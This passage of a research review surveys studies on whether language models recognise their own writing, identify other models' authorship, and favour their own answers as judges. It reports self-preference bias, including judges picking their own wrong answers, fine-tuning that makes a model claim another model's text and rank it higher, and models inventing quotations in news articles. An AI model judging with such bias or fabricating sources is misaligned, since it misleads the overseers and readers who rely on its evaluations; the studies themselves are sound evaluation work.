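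Besides length, docstrings (short descriptions of what a function does) were also a cue. GPT-5's solutions nearly always contain one, but only 17% of Grok's do. When exactly one solution in these pairs had a docstring, GPT-5 picked that solution as its own 85% of the time.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed much of the code's style. A program deleted docstrings, comments and type annotations, gave local variables names like v_0 and v_1, and standardized the layout. The five models' solutions still passed and failed the same tests. On the rewritten code, GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. GPT-5's solutions were still usually longer, so it had probably been relying more on documentation than on length. DeepSeek's accuracy against GPT-5 rose from 30.5% to 56.5%, because it no longer favored GPT-5's code.

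The researchers repeated 12 of their tests in this way, and ten of the results were no longer statistically distinguishable from chance. The other two were below chance because the models still favored the longer solution. These tests could have missed a modest remaining ability, since the margins of error on the ten results extend up to 14 percentage points from 50%.

The rewritten code still contained evidence of authorship. A simple classifier trained on the frequencies of short character sequences picked out GPT-5's solutions in 93–96% of the pairs tested. The models did not use that evidence when asked which code was theirs.

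In some of the repeated tests, the judge had to identify another model's code. It saw two solutions, was told which two models had written them, and had to say which solution came from a particular model. When the two models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.3-Codex correctly identified Claude's code only 7.8% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the judge could clearly tell the two styles apart, but it swapped the names. Claude Opus had written almost no docstrings, and the judge tended to attribute the documented code to Claude. That would have been a reasonable guess for Claude Haiku 4.5, which documents 98% of its solutions.

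Barkhordar and Thapa also tested whether models favored their own code when asked to choose the better of two solutions, with no mention of authorship. A model may choose its own code because that code is better, so they compared each model's choices with those of other judges on the same pairs. For instance, all three judges who compared GPT-5's code with DeepSeek's chose GPT-5's about 71% of the time.

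Only Claude Haiku clearly favored itself. It chose its own code over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of pairs, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's code in 63.4% and 64.2% of the same pairs. Much of the difference seems to come from Claude Haiku's preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude Haiku chose that solution 84% of the time, and 76% of the time even when both solutions were by other models. On the rewritten code, its preference for its own solutions disappeared.

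### Why the studies disagree

Models may tend to claim the better text as their own, which could explain much of what Panickssery and colleagues found. GPT-4 was the strongest of their three models, and the weaker models failed to pick out their own text when it was paired with a stronger model's. Human summaries were the easiest to rule out, and the models also tended to rate them lowest. But this tendency does not explain why GPT-4 found Llama 2's summaries no easier to rule out than GPT-3.5's, since Llama 2 was the weakest model and one would expect its work to be easier to reject.

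Comparing two texts helps a model by giving it about twice as much to read, as St. Amand and colleagues point out, and by exposing stylistic differences that would be hard to notice in either text alone. The model can also pick whichever text it judges better, which produces high scores for strong models and low scores for weak ones. With a single text, the result depends much more on the model's tendency to answer "yes".

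The wording of the question affects how willing a model is to claim a text. St. Amand and colleagues told the models that half of the texts, shown one at a time, were their own, so always saying "no" would have been an obvious mistake. The main version of *Know Thyself?* did not tell the models how many of the texts were theirs, so a cautious model could deny them all. Asking which of two texts is more likely to be the model's own avoids this problem because the model has to choose one.

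Small changes to the wording matter less, at least for code. When Barkhordar and Thapa paraphrased their pairwise question, the below-chance scores changed by up to ten percentage points but stayed below chance. A careless prompt can distort scores far more. An early version of their naming test listed the two authors in the same order as their solutions, and most judges scored 86–99% by relying on that order alone.

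The length of an answer can help a model recognize its own text or mislead it. Davidson and colleagues found that longer answers strengthened the models' bias towards a particular position. Llama 3 8B increasingly chose the first answer, for example, and Claude 3 Opus the last. Limiting answers to 100 or 250 words changed some individual scores but not the models' shared ranking, so length alone did not explain their results. Length had a larger effect in other studies. Barkhordar and Thapa cite a 2025 experiment in which equalizing length removed most of Llama 3 8B's ability to distinguish its text from other models'.

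### What survives the controls

The best evidence that untrained models have some ability to recognize their own text comes from comparing authors of similar quality. St. Amand and colleagues fitted a line relating each model's accuracy to its lead in Arena rating over the other author, then calculated how accurate the model would be against an author with the same rating. If models only picked the better text as their own, this accuracy should be about 50%. The table gives the results, with a model counted separately with and without step-by-step reasoning.

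| How the texts appeared | Average accuracy at equal rating | Models clearly above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pair in the user's message | 59.9% | 17 of 23 |
| Single text in the user's message | 54.0% | 19 of 23 |
| Pair as earlier assistant turns | 59.8% | 9 of 12 |
| Single text as an earlier assistant turn | 51.6% | 8 of 12 |

Some models did much better than average. Qwen 3.0 80B reached 78% with pairs of texts in the user's message, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 79% with pairs presented as earlier assistant turns. With single texts in the user's message, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 reached about 62% and 60%. These lower scores may be more impressive, because the models had no second text for comparison.

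These are estimates from a fitted line, and a few extrapolate far beyond the data. Llama 3.1 8B often scored below chance in the tests with pairs, yet its estimate against an equally rated opponent is 64%. It had no such opponent, since the next-lowest-rated model was 82 points higher. When the researchers looked only at authors within 20 points of each other, some models still beat chance, but there were too few comparisons for a firm conclusion.

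A larger problem is that St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or for whether answers were correct. A model that writes longer texts than its equally rated rivals, and claims whichever text is longer, would seem to recognize itself. Their result therefore shows that general quality does not fully explain the apparent self-recognition, but a surface habit like those Barkhordar and Thapa found in code could explain the rest.

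In the code study, two of the 15 results with single solutions remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Both were from Grok 4 Fast, with balanced accuracies of 54.0% and 58.2%. In the better of the two, Grok labeled 89% of its own solutions as its own, but also 72% of other models' solutions, so its answers would be of little use for identifying its own code in practice.

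Stronger models may do better. In both 2026 studies, all the models that judged their own work dated from 2025 or earlier, and most of those in the code study were small or fast versions. St. Amand and colleagues found that higher-rated models generally recognized their own text more accurately, although the quality habit explains part of that trend.

St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B to recognize their own text, using small sets of examples, half of which the model had written itself. Training with one test format generally improved accuracy with the others, and training in one subject usually helped in other subjects, though less reliably with code. When used as judges on a standard benchmark, two of the three trained models also tended to rank their own answers higher, most clearly after training on pairs.

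The researchers used the same method to train GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen's text as its own, and this false recognition also carried over to new formats. When the retrained model acted as a judge, it ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to claim text in a particular style, whether or not that style is its own.

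## Can a model name the model that wrote a text?

The strongest models of late 2026 can nearly always name the company when a text was written by an OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. But they almost never name a recent model version correctly, even when they wrote the text themselves. They seem to rely on what they have learned about an author's style, as a well-read person does when identifying a novelist. The main evidence is the November 2026 study by Desai and colleagues.

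### The prompt

Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or a machine wrote a text, which model wrote it, and which person wrote it. They gave the models no worked examples and no list of candidates. For the second question, they told the model that a language model had written the text and asked it to name the developer, the model family and the specific version.

The rest of the prompt hardly changed between questions. For each feature it noticed, the model gave an exact quotation and said which author the feature pointed to, how strongly and why. It then weighed the evidence, named the deciding factor and answered. For the second and third questions, it also gave a confidence between 0 and 1. For the first, it estimated what share of the prose and of the ideas came from a machine, and a share of 0.5 or more counted as "machine".

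### Person or machine

For the first question, Desai and colleagues pooled 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. People wrote 11,689 of them unaided, and models wrote 16,149. In another 8,539, a model wrote or edited prose based on a person's ideas, and in the last 50, a person wrote up a model's ideas. The researchers gave the four groups equal weight when they averaged accuracy, so the 50 documents counted as much as the 16,149.

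By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon were right about the prose 94–95% of the time. They did worst on machine prose with human ideas, at 81–83%, partly because this group is defined to include human texts that a model had barely edited. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. The trained detector Pangram 4.1 does not count such light editing as machine writing, so the researchers left this group out when they compared Pangram with the models. On the other three groups, the models scored 98–99% and Pangram 98%.

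Since the datasets are public, the models might have seen some of the documents in training. To check, Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 and Sol on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction, so memorized answers can't explain much of the result.

### Which company's model

For the second question, Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies, dating from September 2024 to October 2026, write new texts. Each model received the same 75 assignments: 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. The models refused a few assignments, leaving 2,542 texts. The median length was about 2,000 words for stories and 900 to 1,000 for news articles and opinion pieces.

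Five models then tried to name the author of each text. The table shows how often they were right.

| Model asked | Right company, all texts | Right company, texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Right company, texts from the other eight | Right family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
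| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The top three models distinguish texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models almost perfectly. Fable 5.2 made two errors in 973 texts. Text length hardly affected its accuracy or that of Opus 5.5, and both were right about all 29 texts under 500 words, although that is a small sample.

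When Fable 5.2 named Anthropic, it was right only 51% of the time, and when it named OpenAI, 39%, because it also attributed many texts by other companies' models to them. These scores therefore do not mean that an answer of "Claude" is 98% reliable. The problem might be smaller in ordinary use, since 21 of the 34 writers in the sample came from the eight smaller sources.

GPT-6.1 Sol is a recent model from a leading company, yet it did far worse than the top three. It attributed 93% of all texts to OpenAI or Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attributed 99% to them. Both models cited certain features as typical of GPT or Claude, but also described many other models' texts as having those features.

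The top three models gave similar descriptions of each company's style. They associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and open admissions that a fact was missing. Claude's texts had dry wit, quiet endings and a charitable view of the other side. Gemini's had stacked adjectives, clichés and, in news articles, invented sources and quotations. Punctuation was also a cue, since GPT left out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude put spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixed curly and straight quotation marks.

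Some of these marks would be easy to remove. Barkhordar and Thapa found that models matching code to a named author scored at most 82%, and length alone could separate that pair of authors 89% of the time. Naming the company behind a piece of prose might also depend partly on such surface features, but typography is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 did about as well in other languages. On opinion pieces in seven languages, including Hindi, Polish and Japanese, it named the right company for 98.2% of texts from the three large companies, compared with 99.1% in English.

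### Why the exact version is hard

Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by the three oldest models, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Command A, which all date from before mid-2025. It named the exact model for one of the 1,792 texts by the 24 models from 2026. Opus 5.5 was right about roughly half of the texts by the three oldest models and none of the texts by the 2026 models. When these detectors got the version wrong, they typically named an older model from the same company.

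The likely reason is that a developer collects most of a model's training data before the model exists. The data can include a lot of text by its predecessors, often with their names attached, as when people post a chatbot's answer and mention which chatbot wrote it, but little or none by the new model. Later training may show the model its own replies, but not necessarily with its name or a description of its style. The model therefore learns how its company's earlier models write. If it writes similarly, its own text leads it to the right company but an older model's name.

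This explains how Opus 5.5 could recognize the makers of two models released after it. It attributed 94.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's texts to OpenAI and 98.7% of Gemini 4 Argon's to Google. Its training data included no text from either model, but presumably included plenty from their predecessors.

It also seems to take time for a model's name to become associated with its style. Fable 5.2's training data run to June 2026, but it almost never named the eight models, of the 24 from that year, that had come out by the end of April. It attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, released in January, to the right company, Moonshot, so it could recognize the style without knowing the version. The developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how much of each model's text the data contain.

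Stated confidence is a poor guide to whether the version is right. Argon was supposed to state its confidence in the whole identification. On texts from the three large companies, it gave a confidence of 0.9 or more in about two-thirds of its answers, but it named the exact model for only 7% of all texts.

### What changed since October 2025

Thirteen months earlier, the ten models in *Know Thyself?* had done no better than guessing when they picked a text's author from a list. The newer results show that models can tell one another's writing apart in some cases, but the earlier finding largely holds for exact authorship, because naming the specific recent model that wrote a text is still close to impossible.

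*Know Thyself?* had judges choose from ten names and counted only the exact name as correct. Three of the names were OpenAI models, so a judge could recognize OpenAI's style and still choose the wrong model. Desai and colleagues used mostly longer texts, gave no list of names and also scored answers that got only the company right.

These differences explain only part of the gap. The other seven names on the list each came from a different company, so knowing the company would have been enough to pick them. Suppose a judge always recognized Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, guessed among the three OpenAI models, and got everything else wrong. It would score

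(1 + 1 + 3 × ⅓) / 10 = 30%

against the 10–11% that the ten models achieved. This assumes that the judge recognized the names on the list as real models, which GPT-5 did not always do with its own. Even so, the judges themselves have probably improved. One trace from GPT-5 in the older study gives an idea of what was missing. It named Claude as the author because of the phrase "not merely", but Gemini had written the text and used that phrase much more often than Claude did. GPT-5 had learned a reputation, and it was wrong.

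Nobody has reported running the 2025 models on the 2026 test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better judges and how much from an easier question. Progress has also been uneven. The 2025 models attributed nearly every text to GPT or Claude, and GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still do.

### When one model sounds like another

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each misattributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They misattributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's M3 to GPT. Fable 5.2's errors are the most informative because it could identify some of these companies' earlier models. It named Moonshot for 77% of the texts by Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, but for none of those by Kimi K3, from July.

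To support their suggestion that distillation is the cause, Desai and colleagues cite a September 2026 advisory in which US agencies said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. They also cite Anthropic's report that Zhipu ran a 17-day campaign to collect output from Claude Opus 4.8 shortly before GLM-5.3 came out. For Grok, they cite Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its reports are not neutral evidence.

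There are two other obvious explanations. The detectors might name a famous company whenever they don't recognize a text, or recent models might all be converging on one dense style. Desai and colleagues tested both with Burrows' Delta, an established measure of how far apart two writers' styles are:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here zᵢ(A) is writer A's average on feature i, in standard deviations from the mean of all the texts. The n = 166 features are the frequencies of the 150 most common words and 16 measures of punctuation, sentences and formatting. Two writers with identical habits would have a distance of 0, but two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart.

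The newest Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models, and Qwen3.8 Max, were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, while earlier models from the same companies were at least 0.27 away. The closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT on this measure, the more often the detectors attributed its texts to Claude (rank correlation 0.85), so the detectors were responding to a real resemblance, at least in these cases. The researchers then removed the part of each feature that six measures of dense writing could predict. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in every kind of text, so a shared dense style doesn't fully account for the resemblance.

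The evidence for a link to distillation is still circumstantial. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude more than any other company did, while developing Qwen3.5 through 3.7. Yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba, and the later Qwen3.8 models resemble GPT. If these reports are accurate, distillation doesn't always leave a resemblance strong enough to mislead a detector. Models might also pick up another model's style from ordinary web pages, which now contain a lot of machine-written text.

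Whatever the cause, a resemblance in style between models limits what a model can infer about authorship. If Claude attributes a text by Kimi K3 to its own company's models because it recognizes their style, it will be wrong about who wrote the text even though the resemblance is real.

### Knowing an author from the outside

A model can recognize a style in this way without special access to its own workings. Desai and colleagues showed that the same models can identify people, whose thoughts they can't observe. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so the model must have relied on what it had learned about the reviewers from elsewhere. It identified 76% of the reviews by people whose names it rated most familiar, and none by people whose names it rated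 completely unfamiliar.

This kind of knowledge also helps a model imitate an author. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the username of a Reddit member and the name of a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that person's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. Among the 166 members whom it rated as familiar and had already identified from real comments, it named the intended person from at least one imitation in 45% of cases. Among the 149 who were unfamiliar and unidentified, it never did. (The prompt asked for a human author, so the test doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 could tell that it had written the comments itself.)

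If models had a way of recognizing their own writing that other models lack, they might identify it more accurately than other models do. Four of the five detectors, all except Fable 5.2, were also among the 34 writers. The table shows how often each of the four named the right company for its own texts.

| Author of the texts | Author's own answers | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
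| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.8% | 97.3% | – | 95.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86.7% | 100% | 98.7% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 0% |

In every row, at least two other models did better than the model that wrote the text. Opus 5.5 never gave its exact name for a text it had written. GPT-6.1 Sol's 70.7% is not evidence of self-recognition, because it named OpenAI for 71% of all 2,542 texts.

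Models were also generally no better at identifying texts from their own company. Opus 5.5 named Anthropic for 95.7% of the texts by Claude models, compared with 97.7% for OpenAI's texts and 99.7% for Google's. Fable 5.2 and Argon were also slightly less accurate on their own companies' texts. Sol was the exception. It was more accurate on OpenAI's texts (82.7%) than on the others, but its tendency to answer "OpenAI" probably explains much of that difference.

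Each writer produced only about 75 texts, so the percentages are uncertain, and it is unclear why models did worse on their own texts. The models were also never asked whether they had written a text, and they were not shown the original request. A private signal could exist without affecting these answers. Without such a signal, a model that knows it is a Claude model and recognizes Claude's style can still infer that its own kind of model may have written a text. In principle, a character whose words the model is generating could make the same inference. Another model that knew Claude's style equally well could also conclude that a Claude model may have written the text.

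## Why do models prefer their own text?

When a language model compares its own answer with another model's, it often picks its own, and that answer is often better. Some models still favor their own text after researchers account for quality, but this bias is smaller than early measurements suggested, and some models favor other models' text instead. Recognizing their own text may contribute to the bias, but the effect is hard to isolate because a model's own text is usually also the text it finds most predictable and agrees with most.

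### Separating bias from quality

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measure a judge's bias as the share of pairs in which it picks its own answer, minus the share in which its own answer is better. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of answers, each containing one of its own, and picks its own 70 times. If its answers were better in those 70 pairs and no others, it judged perfectly and its bias is 0. If they were better in only 50, and it picked all 50 plus 20 that were worse, its bias is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

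Opposite errors can cancel out in this measure. A judge that picked 20 of its own worse answers and rejected 20 of its own better ones would score zero. Many researchers therefore look only at pairs where the judge's own answer is worse, so that every vote for it is a mistake. In the example, the judge made that mistake in 20 of 50 such pairs, or 40%.

These measures require knowing which answer is better. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, relied on human votes from Chatbot Arena. When one user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Overall, GPT-4 agreed with 94% of the votes for its own answers and only 42% of the votes against them, a 52-point gap that was the largest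 among the eight models tested.

Even a fair judge could produce such a gap, because human votes contain errors. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and voters choose the worse answer 10% of the time. They would cast 82 votes for GPT-4, 1 of them wrong, and 18 against it, 9 of them wrong. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 50% of the votes against it, a gap of 49 points. GPT-4 won 88% of the votes that Wataoka and colleagues used to test it, so voters' errors may explain part of its score.

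Panickssery and colleagues found a sign of bias that doesn't depend on measuring quality. Suppose two models summarize the same texts, then compare their summaries, and each prefers its own 60% of the time. For at least 20% of the texts, both models then prefer their own summary, and they can't both be right. For every two models in the study, the self-preference scores added up to more than 100%. This indicates that at least one of the two was biased, but not which one or why.

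### Training a model to recognize itself

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. To test this, they used training to change how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized their own summaries, then measured whether preference changed too. The training used pairs of summaries of the same news article, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person. The model learned to answer "1" or "2" to identify its own. The researchers trained versions on 2, 10 and 500 examples. They then asked each version, in separate questions, which summary in a new pair it had written and which was better.

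The better a version recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was close to linear. It also held when the researchers trained a model on one news dataset and tested it on the other. Within individual pairs, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer a summary more strongly when it was more confident of having written it, with a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.82 depending on the version and dataset.

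Fine-tuning can change a model in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions on tasks unrelated to authorship. Some versions learned to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. Others learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These versions fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference. They would have departed from it if fine-tuning in general had raised preference without affecting recognition.

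This control leaves some doubt about what the models learned. If a model's own summaries tend to be longer, training it to notice length might change both scores. Panickssery and colleagues argue that length is not a competing explanation if the model uses it to recognize its own text. That is reasonable, but "recognition" might then mean little more than choosing the longer text.

They also checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, which would have given the models a good reason to prefer them. When a few runs that damaged the model's writing were excluded, judges slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning. Their average preference for the summaries from after fine-tuning was 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference. Preference could still drive recognition, because models often say they wrote whichever text they think is better.

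Another concern is that the two questions were similar. In both, the model saw an article and two summaries and had to answer "1" or "2". Training a model to pick its own summary for one question might have taught it to do the same for the other. Later work by St. Amand and colleagues makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because their recognition training also affected how models ranked answers on a standard benchmark.

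In a simpler experiment, Panickssery and colleagues left the models as they were and labeled each summary with its source, sometimes swapping the labels. On XSUM articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail articles, or for Llama 2.

Other experiments with labels and names have found similar effects. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites a finding by Chae and colleagues that a "self" label alone can change a judge's scores. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes word-association tests in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly favored themselves when the prompt gave their true identity. When the prompt identified them as the rival model, their preferences shifted sharply towards the rival. Telling a model who wrote a text, or which model it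 is, can therefore change its preferences. But without a label, a judge would first have to work out who wrote the text.

### Three explanations

The table compares the three main explanations. More than one may be true, even for the same judge.

| Explanation | Main evidence for it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recognizes its own text | Training a model to recognize its text makes the model prefer that text more | Hiding the author's identity reduces the bias |
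| The judge likes predictable text | Judges favor text with low perplexity, and their own text usually has it | The judge also favors predictable text by others |
| The judge is often right | Models that solve problems well also judge solutions well | The apparent bias disappears once researchers account for quality |

Recognition is the explanation with the most direct experimental support, because training models only on authorship also changed their judgments of quality. This happened even when the recognition was false. St. Amand and colleagues trained a model to identify another model's text as its own, and it also came to favor that text as a judge.

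### Predictable text

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that model judges favor text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. They calculated the perplexity of both answers in each pair under the judge model, grouped the pairs by the difference, and compared how often the judge and human voters preferred the first answer in each group. Most of the six models preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did.

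For those four models, the pattern was much the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. All six models also gave their own answers lower perplexity, on average, than other models' answers. A judge could therefore favor its own answers without recognizing them. This evidence is limited because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with by far the largest bias score, and didn't change the perplexity of any text to see whether the verdicts changed too.

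A later experiment, in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), used models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families, but never saw an answer it had written itself.

The Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama judges each supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did. Qwen's answers won 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, whose answers received less support overall, and it was 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so judges from any family would have tended to choose Qwen's. Before this comparison, the Qwen judge had seemed to favor its family by 16 points and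 the Yi judge not at all.

Predictability seems to account for much of this family bias. The judges' average perplexity was about 2 on answers from their own family and about 4 on other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. They don't claim that predictability caused 61% of the effect, since something else about the text could affect both its predictability and the verdict. The judges might also have recognized their family's style, which is broader than recognizing their own text.

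Żatuchin's analysis suggests that models can share a strong preference for machine-written text without favoring their own much. It used data from Laurito and colleagues, who had five models choose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

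Żatuchin found that models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, after accounting for how attractive each author's text was in general and how readily each judge chose machine text. The 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the models may have had no preference for their own descriptions. The test would very likely have detected a bias of five points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so the question is relevant to his business.

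### When the judge is right, and when it is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested judges on math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven models compared their answers with those of the same seven other models. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the subject.

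When the strongest judges chose their own answers, they were usually right, so a model's high rate of choosing itself can be a sign of competence. In math pairs where only one answer was right, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answers were correct, as were 95% of a large Llama model's. On the other two subjects, the figures for these judges ranged from 81% to 89%.

The same judges did badly when their own answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time when it had solved a math problem incorrectly and the other model had solved it correctly. This could be bias toward its own text, but the model might also be repeating the error it made when solving the problem, in which case it might choose the same wrong answer even if someone else had written it.

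Roytburg and colleagues tested that possibility. They started with questions that the judge had answered worse than another model, and recorded the probability that it voted for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with a third model's, which was also worse than the better answer, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. A judge that can't tell which answer is right should vote for the worse answer about equally often in both cases, so only the amount by which the first probability exceeds the second could be self-preference.

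They applied this control to 37,448 pairs, using the setups of four earlier studies. Only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded the control, and 51% of the results remained statistically significant. The table gives some examples.

| Judge | Task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
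| Qwen2.5 72B | Math problems | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | General instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 | 873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math problems | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 | 173 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

Some bias clearly remains, often in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B's excess on math problems is based on only 20 questions, but the model also had an excess of 19.3 points on multiple-choice questions. The GPT results are more surprising, because they come from the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used. Both GPT models were less likely to choose their own worse summary than another model's. This finding depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were worse. The retest used ordinary versions of the two models, so it does not overturn the fine-tuning result.

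The third model's mistake may differ from the judge's, which could make one answer easier to reject. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were consistent but less precise. However, their control doesn't separate recognition from predictability. A judge's own wrong answer is probably more predictable to it than another model's, so either could explain the remaining bias.

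The two studies also differ on whether it helps to have the judge reason before it votes. Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models favored themselves more after reasoning.

### Changing the words

If judges favor their own text because they recognize it, disguising the text should make them fairer. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an answer and gave a short reason. It then judged its own response against another model's, in pairs where only one answer was correct. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it which response it had written. When its own response was wrong, its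 preference for that response correlated at 0.63 with its claim to have written it.

Another model then replaced two words in the judge's response with synonyms. This made the five main judges less likely to recognize their own responses and less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. The effect was larger for a judge's own altered responses than for other models' altered responses. Human annotators found no difference in quality between the original and altered versions, so worse writing is unlikely to explain the result.

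The table shows what happened with four additional judges.

| Judge | Chose the correct response when its own was wrong | Recognized its own response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Mistral Small improved most as a judge, although it had hardly ever recognized its own responses. A small test with code gave a similar result. After another model restyled Llama 3.3 70B's incorrect programs, Llama chose GPT-3.5's correct programs 55% of the time, up from 23%, but its recognition of its own code stayed at about 14%. Changing the wording or style can therefore reduce self-preference with little or no change in measured recognition.

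Predictability could also explain the synonym effect. Small changes usually make a model's own text less predictable to that model, which is what DetectGPT relies on. The same changes would affect other judges less. A judge that prefers predictable text would therefore react most strongly to changes in its own text, as Mahbub and Feng observed.

They next tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge paraphrase the other model's response, so that both responses were in the judge's own words. They expected recognition and self-preference to fall further, but both increased. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when style no longer distinguishes the responses, the judge picks the one it agrees with. The judge could also infer that it had probably written the response that matched its own answer to the question.

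One experiment compared the effects of style and agreement by having the judge write an explanation for the other model's correct answer and the other model write one for the judge's incorrect answer. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer when they had written the explanation for it, while the two weaker judges became less accurate. For the stronger judges, the explanation sometimes had more influence than their original choice. These judges may have recognized their own writing, but they may also have written more convincing explanations.

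Removing differences in style can also reduce self-preference on open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer. *Beyond the Surface* (Żatuchin, 2025) reports that rewriting both responses in the same style reduced judges' self-preference by a third to a half. Agreement may matter less on these tasks, because two good responses need not contradict each other.

### Responses of equal quality

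Another approach is to compare only responses that are about equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 20 other models' responses to 100 prompts, and treated two responses as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their responses scored 9.25 and 9.375.

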